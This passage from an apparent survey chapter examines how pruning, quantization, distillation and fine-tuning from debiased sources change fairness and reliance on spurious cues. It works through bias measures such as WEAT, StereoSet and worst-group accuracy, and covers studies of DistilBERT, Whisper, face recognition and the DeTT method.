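The first and last rows have nearly the same average accuracy, but accuracy on the rarest classes differs by almost 26 points. The unevenness score comes from *Measure Twice, Cut Once*, a follow-up by the same group (Blakeney, Atkinson and colleagues, 2021). It is the variance across classes of the relative change in false positive and false negative rates from the original network to the pruned one, scaled so that random guessing scores 1.

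The score measures departures from the original network, so a pruned network that copied an unfair original perfectly would score zero. This makes it less surprising that the pruned networks with internal features most similar to the original's had the lowest scores, a finding Blakeney and colleagues offer as an explanation of why distillation works. The accuracy figures for rare classes don't have this problem, but *Simon Says* doesn't specify whether the teacher had also trained on the reduced data. If the teacher had trained on all the images, it could have taught the student about rare classes from data the student lacked, as well as limiting the damage from pruning.

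Pruning doesn't always cause such damage. In *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023) pruned networks to less than 10% of their original weights without substantially increasing bias, although bias rose when they pruned further.

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models*, found a similar contrast between pruning and distillation in Whisper, a family of models that transcribe speech. Pruning half the weights of the largest model raised the share of words it got wrong by 7.9 percentage points for Black speakers but only 0.4 for Asian speakers, more than doubling the gap between the two groups. But distilled versions had narrower gaps than their teachers in 21 of 27 settings.

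That result shows that distillation usually didn't amplify the teacher's bias, but the study had no undistilled students, so it can't show whether the students were fairer than they would have been without a teacher. Ginjala and colleagues also summarise each setting by dividing the worst group's error rate by the best group's, and this ratio can improve even when error rates rise for every group. In one of their tests of quantization, which stores weights with fewer digits, errors rose from 9.6% to 12.3% for Canadian speakers and from 24.9% to 27.8% for African speakers. The ratio fell from 2.6 to 2.3, although the gap between them in percentage points grew slightly.

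### Teaching with synthetic faces

Face recognition offers a useful test because students can train on computer-generated faces. Several large collections of photographs are no longer public, partly because the people in them hadn't consented. Neto, Colakovic and colleagues (2024), in *How Knowledge Distillation Mitigates the Synthetic Gap in Fair Face Recognition*, asked whether a model trained on real faces could pass on its skill through generated ones. Their teacher, a ResNet-100, had trained on real photographs of 28,000 people, divided equally among four ethnic groups. Students learned both to match its embeddings and to identify the faces in their own training data.

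They tested each model on 6,000 pairs of real photographs per group, asking whether both showed the same person. These are the results for a ResNet-34 with one of the two loss functions they tried:

| Student's training images | Distilled | Best group's accuracy | Worst group's accuracy | Gap, in points | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | No | 96.7% | 94.0% | 2.7 | 1.83 |
| Real | Yes | 96.9% | 95.0% | 1.9 | 1.63 |
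| 70% real, 30% synthetic | No | 94.9% | 91.0% | 3.9 | 1.76 |
| 70% real, 30% synthetic | Yes | 96.8% | 94.4% | 2.4 | 1.75 |
| Synthetic | No | 88.9% | 80.5% | 8.3 | 1.75 |
| Synthetic | Yes | 95.3% | 90.1% | 5.2 | 2.11 |

The teacher's gap was 1.9 points. Distillation brought every student's gap closer to that figure, and the worst-served group gained accuracy each time, including 9.5 points with synthetic images alone. This strongly supports the view, because the benefit doesn't come from making the best-served group worse off.

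With synthetic images, however, distillation raised the ratio of the worst group's error rate to the best group's, because it reduced the best group's error rate by 58% and the worst group's by only 49%. Neto and colleagues report that this ratio improves with real or mixed images, but there are exceptions, such as a ResNet-50 trained on real images, for which it rose from 1.80 to 1.95. With 6,000 pairs per group, chance alone can change a group's accuracy by a few tenths of a percentage point, so the smaller changes in the ratio mean little.

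The teacher's balanced training data probably matter here. The student trained on synthetic images, but much of its skill with real faces came from the teacher. A teacher trained mostly on white faces could have passed on a wider gap through the same images.

### Results that vary by group and student

A student can be fairer than its teacher in one respect and less fair in another. *Distilling Foundation Models for Agentic What-If Reasoning* (2026) reports a test on census records in which the equalized odds difference by sex fell from 9.3 points in the teacher to 8.0 in the student, but the difference by race rose from 43.1 to 49.0. The true positive rate rose for every racial group, but by different amounts. The test set had only about 2,000 people and included racial groups with as few as 20, so the result by race is less reliable.

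The type of student also matters. Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Tabular Foundation Models for Structured Health Data*, distilled six large models into small ones on 19 healthcare datasets. Students built from decision trees largely preserved their teachers' fairness, while small neural networks widened the fairness gaps. The neural networks also matched their teachers less closely, keeping about 90% of the teachers' AUROC, compared with about 99% for one of the tree-based methods. This would be expected from the limits on the student's gap, since a student that matches its teacher poorly has more room to become less fair.

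Results for embeddings are also mixed. *On the social bias of speech self-supervised models* (2024) found that distilling speech embedding models generally increased gender bias and reduced age bias. The student's size made little difference to either.

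## Why studies of distilled language encoders disagree

BERT is a language encoder, a model that turns text into embeddings. DistilBERT is a student of BERT with half as many layers. Researchers have compared the social biases of the two models, with conflicting results. Silva, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2021), in *Towards a Comprehensive Understanding and Accurate Evaluation of Societal Biases*, reported that DistilBERT often had much stronger gender and racial biases than BERT. Sharma, Anand and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Social Biases in Recent Large Pre-Trained Models*, found DistilBERT generally less biased than BERT. Leteno, Gourru and colleagues (2024), in *An investigation of structures responsible for gender bias in BERT and DistilBERT*, fine-tuned both models to identify occupations from biographies and found them about equally fair for most occupations.

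These groups compared the same pair of models, so differences between their tests must explain much of the disagreement. Silva and colleagues compared embeddings and sentence likelihoods, Sharma and colleagues used pairs of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, and Leteno and colleagues measured errors on a practical task.

### Association tests

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) measures whether words for one group of people lie closer to certain ideas than words for another group do. The similarity of two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Each word w for a person gets an association score:

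s(w) = average similarity to the first set of ideas − average similarity to the second set

The test then compares the two groups, A and B:

d = (average s in group A − average s in group B) / standard deviation of s over both groups

Here is an example with invented similarities, where the first set of ideas is "office" and "salary" and the second is "home" and "children".

| Word | Office | Salary | Home | Children | s |
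|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| he | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.39 | +0.07 |
| man | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.41 | +0.01 |
| she | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.44 | −0.01 |
| woman | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.46 | −0.07 |

The male words average +0.04 and the female words −0.04, a difference of 0.08. Dividing this by the standard deviation of the four scores, 0.05, gives a d of 1.6. A d of zero would mean no difference between the groups, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 a large effect.

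Dividing by the standard deviation makes it risky to compare a student with its teacher. Suppose a student gives both male words a score of +0.02 and both female words −0.02. The difference between the genders is 0.04, half the teacher's, but the standard deviation has fallen to 0.02, so d rises to 2. A student can therefore look more biased than its teacher because it treats similar words more uniformly, even though its associations are weaker.

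The Sentence Embedding Association Test (SEAT) applies the same formula to whole sentences, such as "This is a man", because encoders like BERT give a word a different embedding in each context.

### Stereotype sentence pairs

StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, the two collections that Sharma and colleagues used, contain pairs of sentences that differ in whether they express a stereotype. The usual score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence, and the ideal is 50%.

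However, a model that can't tell the sentences apart will also score 50%. Suppose a teacher prefers the stereotype in 62% of pairs. A student that keeps this preference on two thirds of the pairs but chooses at random on the rest will score about 58%, and will look less biased only because it has become worse at judging sentences.

*DiFair* (2023) tests whether models favour a gender in neutral sentences and whether they pick the right gender when the sentence makes it clear. Distillation cut performance on the second kind of sentence by more than 25%. The paper suggests that the distilled models looked less biased on neutral sentences because they gave all gendered words low probabilities, which limited how far the probabilities of male and female words could differ.

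Research on quantization shows that two bias tests can move in opposite directions when compression weakens a model. In *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025) compressed an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to 3 bits per weight, which lowered its accuracy on a broad knowledge test from 63.1% to 42.6%. Its preference for stereotyped sentences fell from 73.4% to 66.7%. But on questions that gave no grounds for choosing either person, its bias score rose from 3.8 to 13.0, meaning its answers followed stereotypes more often.

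The method of scoring sentences also matters. *Unmasking the Mask* (2021) reports that earlier methods systematically overestimate bias in models like BERT. Zalkikar and Chandra (2024), in *Measuring Social Biases in Masked Language Models by Proxy of Prediction Quality*, found that other methods tend to underestimate the bias a model picks up when it trains further on sentences biased towards disadvantaged groups.

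### Opposite results for the same model

Silva and colleagues used two further tests on sentences about emotions. One compares the probabilities a model gives to whole sentences about different groups, and the other compares the probabilities it gives to each group as the subject. Both produce a statistic that is zero when the probabilities don't differ between groups. On the whole-sentence test for racial bias, DistilRoBERTa was less biased than its teacher, RoBERTa, scoring 11 compared with 21. On the subject test, it was more biased than RoBERTa for three of the four emotions, scoring 6.9 compared with 2.8 for anger, for example.

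Fine-tuning RoBERTa with a penalty on its WEAT association scores lowered the score linking men with careers from 0.91 to almost zero. A developer who relied on WEAT alone would have called the model debiased, but the statistic for gender preference in the choice of an angry person rose from 10.6 to 37.3.

Practical tasks avoid some of these problems because they measure errors that could affect people. In the experiment by Leteno and colleagues, DistilBERT was at least as fair as BERT on the occupations with the most uneven gender ratios. The choice of data mattered more than the model. The average equalized odds difference was 0.13 when each occupation had equal numbers of women and men, and 0.42 when the data kept their original imbalance. Balancing helped far more here than in the RoBERTa experiments by Steed and colleagues, possibly because Leteno and colleagues seem to have balanced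 the test biographies too.

### Students with 1 to 12 layers

Comparisons of published models can't show which part of distillation changes bias, so Hessenthaler, Strubell and colleagues (2022) trained their own models in *Bridging Fairness and Environmental Sustainability in Natural Language Processing*. They fine-tuned BERT three times, from different random starting points, for each of two tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and rating how similar two sentences are. They distilled these teachers into students with 1 to 12 layers. In a separate experiment, they kept the students at four layers and varied the embedding size from 96 to 768 dimensions.

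They ran WEAT and SEAT for gender, race, age and illness, and added a test of gender bias for each task. One test uses 1.9 million sentence pairs such as "The physician bought a car" and "The woman bought a car". Neither sentence implies or rules out the other, so the right answer is always "neutral", and a model that gives other answers is probably relying on stereotypes. The other test pairs a sentence about a profession, such as "A nurse is walking", with one about a man or a woman, and checks whether the model's similarity rating changes with the gender.

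The students' biases were usually close to their teachers', and Hessenthaler and colleagues concluded that students inherit bias. On the inference task, students with 6 to 12 layers were often more biased than their teachers, except on the illness test. Bias was highest at four layers on most tests. In smaller students, bias mostly fell below the teachers' level, but accuracy also dropped sharply. Narrower embeddings had broadly similar effects.

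The three teachers also differed greatly from one another, more in bias than in accuracy. A small test set can't explain these differences on the inference task, which had almost two million test items. With three runs, a standard 90% confidence interval extends about 1.7 standard deviations either side of the average, so only large differences between students and teachers are detectable.

Model size can't fully explain why some distilled students are more biased than their teachers. Hessenthaler and colleagues suggest that small models exploit biases in their data more than large ones do, but the 12-layer students were as large as their teachers and about as accurate, yet often more biased. These students started from random weights and saw only the inference data, while the teachers started from BERT's pretrained weights, and this difference may matter more than size. The experiment shows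 that students resemble their teachers, but it had no undistilled students for comparison, so some of the resemblance could come from shared training data.

### The dispute with Xu and Hu

Xu and Hu (2022), in *Can Model Compression Improve NLP Fairness?*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They distilled GPT-2, a text-generating model, into students with 4 to 10 layers. Smaller students produced less toxic text. On WinoBias, a set of 1,584 sentence pairs, they also more often chose the sentence that contradicted a gender stereotype. Their StereoSet scores did not clearly change. Hessenthaler and colleagues say their own results are in stark contrast to these.

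Xu and Hu started four of their six students with layers copied from GPT-2, while Hessenthaler and colleagues started their main students from random weights. When Hessenthaler and colleagues varied which layers they copied from the teacher, both accuracy and bias changed considerably. The initial weights could account for part of the disagreement, but nobody has repeated Xu and Hu's experiment with both kinds of initial weights and several runs.

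The test may account for more of the disagreement. Xu and Hu's smaller students had higher perplexity, meaning they predicted text less well, and a weaker model's choices between two sentences move towards 50%. They acknowledge that this could explain the apparent improvement. They also mention chance, since with 1,584 pairs a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 2.5 points. Both concerns apply less directly to the toxicity results because those come from text the models generated.

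### Where DistilBERT's gender bias comes from

Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Why Knowledge Distillation Amplifies Gender Bias and How to Mitigate*, retrained DistilBERT on 30% of its original data to find out which parts of the process raised its bias. They measured bias as the average of six SEAT scores for associations between gender and careers, mathematics and science. Students with fewer layers had higher average scores (correlation −0.82).

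DistilBERT is trained with three losses. One trains it to match the teacher's output probabilities, another to match the direction of the teacher's embeddings, and the third to fill in missing words. Removing the output-matching loss lowered average bias, so Ahn and colleagues concluded that distillation itself contributes to the bias.

Their remedy, mixup, blends the two genders during distillation. Whenever a word from a list of ten gendered pairs appears, the student receives a blended input embedding and learns from a blended teacher output:

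input = λ × male word's embedding + (1 − λ) × female word's embedding

target = λ × teacher's scores for the male word + (1 − λ) × teacher's scores for the female word

Here λ is a random number between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.3 and the teacher's raw score for "nurse" is 1 after "he" and 4 after "she", the student's target is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.1. Training on many such mixtures makes it harder for the student to learn a sharp distinction between the genders.

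Three of the six tests represent gender with words such as "she" and "he", and the other three use first names. Averaging the two groups separately gives a different result. GLUE is a benchmark of general language tasks, and higher scores are better.

| Training | Bias, gendered words | Bias, names | Bias, all six tests | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three losses | 0.65 | 1.34 | 0.99 | 76.7 |
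| No output-matching loss | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 75.2 |
| Debiased teacher | 0.55 | 1.12 | 0.84 | not given |
| Mixup | 0.27 | 1.20 | 0.74 | 76.7 |

Removing the output-matching loss lowered bias only in the tests with names. In the tests with gendered words, average bias rose. The case against this loss therefore depends on how the test represents gender. (Ahn and colleagues print the overall average without it as 0.670, but their six scores average 0.697.)

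Mixup improved all six scores without lowering the GLUE average, but it reduced bias by 58% in the tests with gendered words and by only 10% in those with names. Nine of the ten word pairs that mixup blended are ordinary gendered words, and the tenth is "Mary" and "John". A model that treats "he" and "she" alike may still treat "Emily" and "Paul" differently. Ahn and colleagues give only one score per model, so their results don't show how much the scores vary between training runs.

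### Swapping gendered words

Gupta, Dhamala and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal*, tested whether a gain on one measure carries over to others. They distilled GPT-2 into a student with half its layers, adding copies of the training text with the gendered words swapped, so that "she is a mother" became "he is a father". They also combined the teacher's predictions for the original and swapped versions.

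The most effective way to combine the two probabilities for each possible next word was to take the higher one, then rescale the results to add up to 1. Suppose that after "She works as a" the teacher model gives "nurse" 30%, "engineer" 5% and "teacher" 65%, and that after "He works as a" it swaps the first two percentages. The higher values are 30%, 30% and 65%, which become 24%, 24% and 52% after rescaling. The student learns these same probabilities for both sentences.

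To measure bias, Gupta and colleagues had the models continue sentences about 18 groups of professions. For each group, they counted the texts with mainly male words and those with mainly female words and divided the smaller count by the larger, so 1 means perfect balance. They then measured associations in the embeddings and trained a classifier on the frozen embeddings to identify occupations from biographies.

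| Model | Gender balance in generated text | Association, career and family | Association, science and arts | Gap between women and men in occupation test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.561 | 0.326 | −0.040 | 10.6 points |
| Ordinary student | 0.492 | 0.314 | −0.065 | 10.0 points |
| Student with both changes | 0.901 | 0.532 | 0.260 | 10.2 points |

The changes nearly balanced the generated text, and the student predicted words almost as well as before. But they strengthened both associations in the table and hardly changed the gap between women and men in the occupation test. Correcting the task data instead of the student, by removing gendered words from the biographies, reduced that gap to 6.6 points.

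The first two rows show the same disagreement without any debiasing. Compared with its teacher, the ordinary student was more biased in the text it generated but slightly less biased in the occupation test. A researcher who used only one of these tests could have concluded that distillation increases bias or that it reduces bias, depending on the test. Cheng and colleagues similarly found that a model's overall robustness to spurious correlations can stay stable after distillation while its reliance on particular cues changes a great deal.

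### Choosing the baseline

Some disagreements disappear with a different baseline. In *Lost in Distillation*, Chvasta, Lees and colleagues (2022) distilled BERT into a much smaller network that detects toxic comments. On sentences that differed only in the identity they mentioned, BERT's AUROC was 0.892. A student trained on about a million comments labelled by BERT reached 0.754, and one trained on 20 million reached 0.791. Chvasta and colleagues warn that distillation can magnify identity-related bias.

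But the same small network scored 0.774 without a teacher, which is between the two students' scores. So most of the loss came from using a smaller network, not from distilling it. Across the seven test sets, the student trained on 20 million comments beat the undistilled network on five, tied on one and did slightly worse on one. These scores measure accuracy on difficult sentences about identity, not the gap between groups.

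Most of the comparisons of BERT with DistilBERT lack an undistilled student. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou's toxic-post experiment included one, so their finding that distillation made DistilBERT fairer is easier to interpret.

The choice of test best explains why Silva and colleagues and Sharma and colleagues disagreed about DistilBERT, because retraining did not introduce differences between the models they compared. Hessenthaler and colleagues' disagreement with Xu and Hu is harder to settle, because their models, tests and initial weights all differed. Chance could explain many of the smaller differences. Hessenthaler and colleagues' three teachers varied so much that a small change in one distilled model's bias score is weak evidence of how distillation affects bias in general.

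## Whether a debiased source gives a debiased target

Correcting a source once would take less work than correcting every model built from it. It would also help developers who have no data on race, sex or other attributes, because only the source's developer would need such data. In most experiments, some of the correction carries over to the target, but the target's own training data can undo much of it.

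### Distilling a debiased teacher

Lee and Lee (2023), in *Debiased Distillation by Transplanting the Last Layer*, ran the most direct test. They used four datasets with spurious correlations:

- Waterbirds consists of birds pasted onto backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and 95% of each kind appear on their usual background, water or land.
- In CelebA, the task is to detect blond hair. Women make up 94% of the blond people.
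- In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic comments. About 61% of toxic comments mention a demographic identity, compared with 40% of the others.
- In MultiNLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When a sentence contains a negation such as "never", 76% of the pairs are contradictions, compared with 30% otherwise.

The teachers were a ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text. Lee and Lee debiased them with group DRO, which chooses the model that minimises this quantity:

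max over g of the average loss in group g

Each group combines a label with a cue, such as waterbirds on land, so the method needs a group label for every training example. Lee and Lee then distilled the teachers into ResNet-18 and DistilBERT students on the same biased data, without using the group labels. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent, with the students' figures averaged over three runs.

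| Model | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debiased teacher | 90.8 | 90.7 | 78.9 | 78.8 |
| Student with ordinary training and no teacher | 33.8 | 44.1 | 57.5 | 14.1 |
| Student distilled at α = 0.5 | 67.9 | 62.0 | 69.1 | 46.2 |
| Student distilled at α = 1 | 84.9 | 84.4 | 74.0 | 51.0 |
| Student debiased directly with group DRO | 81.1 | 86.4 | 77.3 | 47.5 |

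At α = 0.5, the distilled students did 12 to 34 points better than students with ordinary training, so part of the correction reached them. But they were still 10 to 33 points below their teachers. This gap might not have shown up in average accuracy, since on CelebA the student distilled at α = 0.5 averaged 95.6%, higher than the teacher's 92.9%.

Training on the teacher's outputs alone (α = 1) worked much better. These students came within about 6 points of their teachers on the first three datasets. Overall, they did about as well as the students Lee and Lee debiased directly, doing better on two datasets and worse on the other two.

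The MultiNLI figures are weaker evidence about bias because the students did poorly on the whole task. Average accuracy fell 23 points, from 80.3% in the teacher to 57.3% in the student distilled at α = 1, which accounts for most of the 28-point drop in worst-group accuracy. The student with ordinary training averaged only 50.7%, so distillation didn't cause the low accuracy.

Lee and Lee added a small extra network to the image students to make them comparable with students trained by their own method. The extra network hardly affected the comparison. Without it, worst-group accuracy changed by no more than 1.2 points for the students distilled at α = 1 and those debiased directly. The student with ordinary training did worse without it on Waterbirds, with a worst-group accuracy of 18.6%.

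*Adaptive Group Robust Ensemble Knowledge Distillation* (2024) also found that debiasing teachers helps. It trained its teachers normally, then retrained their last layer on data with equal numbers of examples from each group. Students of these debiased teachers had significantly better worst-group accuracy than students of biased teachers.

### How correct labels bring the bias back

A label can be correct and still encourage a student to use the wrong cue. Suppose a bird is partly hidden, and birds that look like it are waterbirds 80% of the time. A debiased teacher ignores the background and gives "waterbird" a probability of 80%. But each kind of bird appears on its usual background 95% of the time, so a student that wants to predict the label should be far more confident when it sees water:

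(0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05) = 99%

For the same bird on land, the figure is 17%. At T = 1, the student with the lowest loss averages each of these predictions with the teacher's 80%, using weights set by α.

| Imitation weight α | Probability of "waterbird" on water | Probability of "waterbird" on land |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 89% | 49% |
| 1 | 80% | 80% |

At α = 0.5, this student narrowly misclassifies a waterbird on land, which its teacher would classify correctly. Lee and Lee, who used a temperature of 4, didn't test this explanation, but it fits the large difference between their results at α = 0.5 and α = 1.

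The best α therefore depends on whether the teacher or the data is more biased. Lukasik and colleagues reduced the teacher's weight on classes where it made confident errors, which makes sense when the teacher is more biased. A developer with a debiased teacher and biased data should give the teacher more weight. Chai and colleagues generally got fairer students by raising α, although they had not debiased their teachers.

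However, ignoring the labels isn't always enough. In *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation*, Chormai, Müller and Montavon (2026) distilled ordinary ImageNet models into small ones that only had to distinguish five kinds of wading bird. They pasted a handwritten digit into a corner of the training photographs, with a different digit for each kind of bird. In the test photographs, the digits were random. The simplest method trained the student only on the teacher's outputs, as at α = 1.

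| Teacher and student | Teacher's accuracy | Outputs only, no digits | Outputs only, digits on half the images | Outputs only, digits on all images | SubDistill, digits on all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 and a smaller version | 97.2% | 90.8% | 83.9% | 45.6% | 86.4% |
| Large convolutional network and a mobile one | 98.4% | 90.0% | 62.7% | 32.0% | 66.9% |
| Vision transformer and a smaller one | 99.6% | 91.9% | 72.7% | 24.0% | 58.3% |

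The teacher's accuracy was measured on test images that all carry random digits, and it remained high because the teacher had never learned to associate the digits with birds. But a student could reproduce the teacher's answers on the training images by using the digits. When every training image had a digit, two of the three students did little better than chance (20%). A teacher this accurate probably gives the right answer a probability close to 1, so its outputs contain little more information than the labels.

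SubDistill, the most successful method, also matches the two models at four of their layers. At each layer, it finds the directions in the teacher's activations that matter most for the five kinds of bird, and trains the student to reproduce the activations along those directions. This may help because the student can use a digit to identify a flamingo, but not to work out how the teacher represents that particular flamingo. But with digits on every image, none of the three other layer-matching methods exceeded 31% accuracy in the two larger pairs.

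All the methods also had an advantage that developers often lack, because Chormai and colleagues chose the settings using validation images on which the digits were random. A developer who didn't know about the spurious cue couldn't create such images.

### Copying the last layer and reweighting the data

Lee and Lee propose a remedy called DeTT, short for "debiasing by teacher transplanting". It has three steps:

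1. Train an ordinary model on the biased data and record which training examples it gets wrong. This model relies on the spurious cue, so its errors should include many of the exceptions, such as waterbirds on land.
2. Copy the teacher's last layer, which turns an embedding into an answer, into the student and freeze it. If the student's embedding is smaller than the teacher's, add a small trainable network to convert it.
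3. Train the rest of the student to reproduce the teacher's embeddings, giving extra weight to the examples from the first step.

The loss in the third step is the average over the training examples of:

k(x) × ‖r(v(x)) − u(x)‖²

As in the loss for feature distillation, u(x) is the teacher's embedding, v(x) is the student's and r converts between them. The weight k(x) is 1 for most examples and a larger number, such as 50, for those the ordinary model got wrong. The labels are not used after the first step. Lee and Lee copied the last layer because earlier research had found that retraining this layer alone could remove much of an ordinary model's bias.

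The table compares worst-group accuracy with and without each part of the method.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation, α = 1 | 84.9 | 84.4 | 74.0 | 51.0 |
| The same, with extra weight on exceptions | 86.3 | 89.1 | not reported | not reported |
| Copied last layer, without extra weight | 71.4 | 89.0 | 74.0 | 64.1 |
| DeTT | 87.5 | 89.5 | 75.0 | 70.2 |

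DeTT had the best result on every dataset in this comparison, and it beat the directly debiased student on all but CivilComments. But its two parts, copying the last layer and giving extra weight to the exceptions, didn't contribute equally. On the image datasets, ordinary distillation with the extra weight came within 1.2 points of DeTT, a difference that could be due to chance. Copying the last layer without the extra weight made results on Waterbirds much worse. The copied layer seems more useful on MultiNLI, where DeTT also raised average accuracy from 57.3% to 74.8%.

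The amount of extra weight also matters. On CelebA, weights of 5 and 20 gave slightly lower worst-group accuracy than no extra weight, so a developer still needs a small set of examples with group labels to choose the weight.

DeTT can also use unlabelled images from elsewhere, because its third step only compares embeddings. Lee and Lee replaced the biased training images with ImageNet photographs, all weighted equally. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 82.1%, compared with 71.4% when the student was trained on equally weighted biased images. This supports the idea that the transfer data had brought the bias back. On CelebA, however, worst-group accuracy fell from 89.0% to 80.6%, perhaps because general photographs are a poor substitute for portraits.

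The benefit also depends on how well the developer has debiased the teacher. In another experiment, Lee and Lee debiased the teachers with JTT ("just train twice"), which trains a model and then trains again with extra weight on the examples it got wrong. These teachers had worst-group accuracies of 86.0% on Waterbirds and 77.2% on CelebA. Their DeTT students reached 77.0% and 78.9%, while students trained with JTT and no teacher reached 80.5% and 77.8%. A developer who can apply the same debiasing method to the student may therefore gain little from a debiased teacher.

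### Eight debiasing methods and five model sizes

Cheng and colleagues tested this more broadly, with eight debiasing methods and four model families: BERT and T5 for language, and ResNets and vision transformers for images. Each family came in five sizes, with BERT ranging from 2 to 24 layers. Some of the methods first train a weak model to learn the bias, then train the main model to focus on the examples the weak model predicts poorly. Another retrains only the last layer on balanced data.

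For each method, they debiased a teacher and a student separately, then trained the student again with both the debiasing method and the teacher. As described earlier, adding the teacher barely changed accuracy on misleading cases. Lee and Lee's table shows large gains, but over a student that hadn't been debiased. Compared with students debiased directly, Lee and Lee's students at α = 1 gained only half a point on average. In both studies, a debiased teacher was roughly a substitute for debiasing the student, so it is mainly useful to a developer who can't debias the student directly.

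Robustness transferred best between models of similar size. Students agreed less with their teachers as the difference in size grew, and a very small student agreed less with a larger teacher than with a smaller one. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a small student may be unable to represent what a much larger teacher has learned. They also suspect that debiasing and imitation compete during the student's training.

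They looked for an explanation by comparing the students' embeddings with their teachers', layer by layer. The embeddings were similar in the early, middle and late layers on ordinary cases, but matched less well in the middle and late layers on misleading cases. This is consistent with students learning how their teachers handle typical inputs but not exceptions.

A second analysis estimated how each part of a model affected its answer. It examined attention heads, which a transformer uses to combine information from different parts of an input. The heads had a moderately positive effect in the teachers and a negative effect in the distilled students. But they also had a negative effect in students trained without a teacher, so the difference may come from the students' size rather than distillation.

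Cheng and colleagues then tested three remedies. The first was to train both models on images with equal numbers from each group and on filtered text designed to contain fewer spurious cues. The second was to distil in steps, from each model to the next smaller one. The third was to start the student from the teacher's weights, copying the first few layers if the student was smaller. The table shows the average differences between teachers and students, in points.

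| Method | Ordinary cases | Misleading cases | Reported difference in robustness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard distillation | 5.1 | 7.3 | 12.7 |
| Better data | 2.3 | 5.4 | 8.2 |
| Distillation in steps | 3.6 | 5.9 | 9.9 |
| Starting from the teacher's weights | 4.7 | 6.5 | 11.5 |

The last column is hard to reconcile with the other two. The robustness gap is accuracy on ordinary cases minus accuracy on misleading ones. If students trail their teachers by 5.1 points on ordinary cases and 7.3 on misleading ones, their gap should be only 2.2 points wider. Even an average that ignored the sign of each difference couldn't exceed 12.4, the sum of the two.

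The accuracy columns are safer to rely on. All three remedies brought students' accuracy closer to their teachers' on both kinds of case, and better data helped most. But by the same subtraction, students trained on better data would still have a gap 3.1 points wider than their teachers'. The remedies therefore improved accuracy more clearly than they reduced reliance on spurious cues.

### Debiasing a language model before fine-tuning

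When a target model is fine-tuned from a debiased source, the correction can survive in the weights it takes from that source. Jin and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning RoBERTa on a first task with a debiasing method, replacing the classifier, and then fine-tuning the whole model on a second task without any debiasing.

Their main method for hate speech reduces the influence of words for social groups, such as "Muslim":

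Loss = label loss + c × Σ φ(w, x)²

The sum runs over the group words w in a text x. Here φ(w, x) is the change in the model's prediction when w is missing, and c sets the strength of the penalty. A second method trains an extra classifier to detect an attribute, such as the writer's dialect, from the embeddings. It also trains the language model to make that classifier fail.

Jin and colleagues measured bias with 77,000 artificial sentences that mention 25 groups. Their score adds up the differences between each group's false positive rate and the overall rate, so a lower score means less bias. Gab is a social network and Stormfront is a white supremacist forum.

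| First and second task | No first task | First task without debiasing | First task with debiasing | Debiasing during the second task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the Gab posts, then the other half | 21.5 | 17.7 | 10.0 | 4.8 |
| Stormfront, then Gab | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| Gab, then Stormfront | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 |

Comparing the two middle columns isolates the effect of debiasing the source, because both models trained on the same two tasks. The effect was large when both tasks used Gab posts, but only 1.8 and 1.4 points when the tasks used data from different sites. The standard deviations across runs were between 0.8 and 3.3 points, so these smaller differences could be due to chance. Much of the apparent benefit over a model with no first task came from the additional training. Debiasing during the second task worked better than debiasing the source in all three cases.

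Harmless newspaper sentences that mention the groups provide somewhat stronger evidence. The Stormfront classifier correctly labeled 81.2% of these sentences as harmless when its Gab source had been debiased, compared with 77.0% when the source had not been debiased.

Results for other biases were mixed:

- Dialect: Jin and colleagues moved a model between two collections of tweets and tested it on posts in African American English, which they assumed to be harmless. It correctly passed 81.2% of these posts with a debiased source and 79.0% with an ordinary one. Here the debiased source also did better than debiasing during the second task, which gave at most 77.5%.
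- Gender: They moved a model from identifying occupations to working out whom a pronoun refers to. The difference in F1, a measure of accuracy, between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences was 8.0 points with no first task, 10.5 with an ordinary source and 9.3 with a debiased one. The first task had made the model more biased, and debiasing removed only part of the increase.
- Several biases at once: They trained a source on Stormfront posts and tweets while correcting for both group words and dialect. Its Gab classifier scored 12.3 or 21.3 on the artificial sentences, depending on the method used for dialect, compared with 12.4 without any debiasing.

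To see why a correction can last, Jin and colleagues tracked the influence of group words during the second round of fine-tuning. With a debiased source, this influence started low and stayed low. Its gradient was also small, so small changes to the weights did little to restore it.

These results are more favourable than those of Steed and colleagues, who found that debiasing RoBERTa before fine-tuning had little effect on the target. One likely reason is that Jin and colleagues' source had learned to ignore group words in a task very similar to the target task, whereas Steed and colleagues edited a general language model, which then had to learn its whole task from biased data.

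Later work also supports both sides. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) reports that its correction transfers between variants of the same model, which it presents as evidence that bias from pretraining persists through fine-tuning. In the experiments reported in *AI Supply Chains* (2025), the target could be fine-tuned in a way that undid the fairness imposed on the source, however strongly the source's developer had enforced it. The choice of source still affected the trade-offs between fairness and other goals in the target.

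### Freezing the correction

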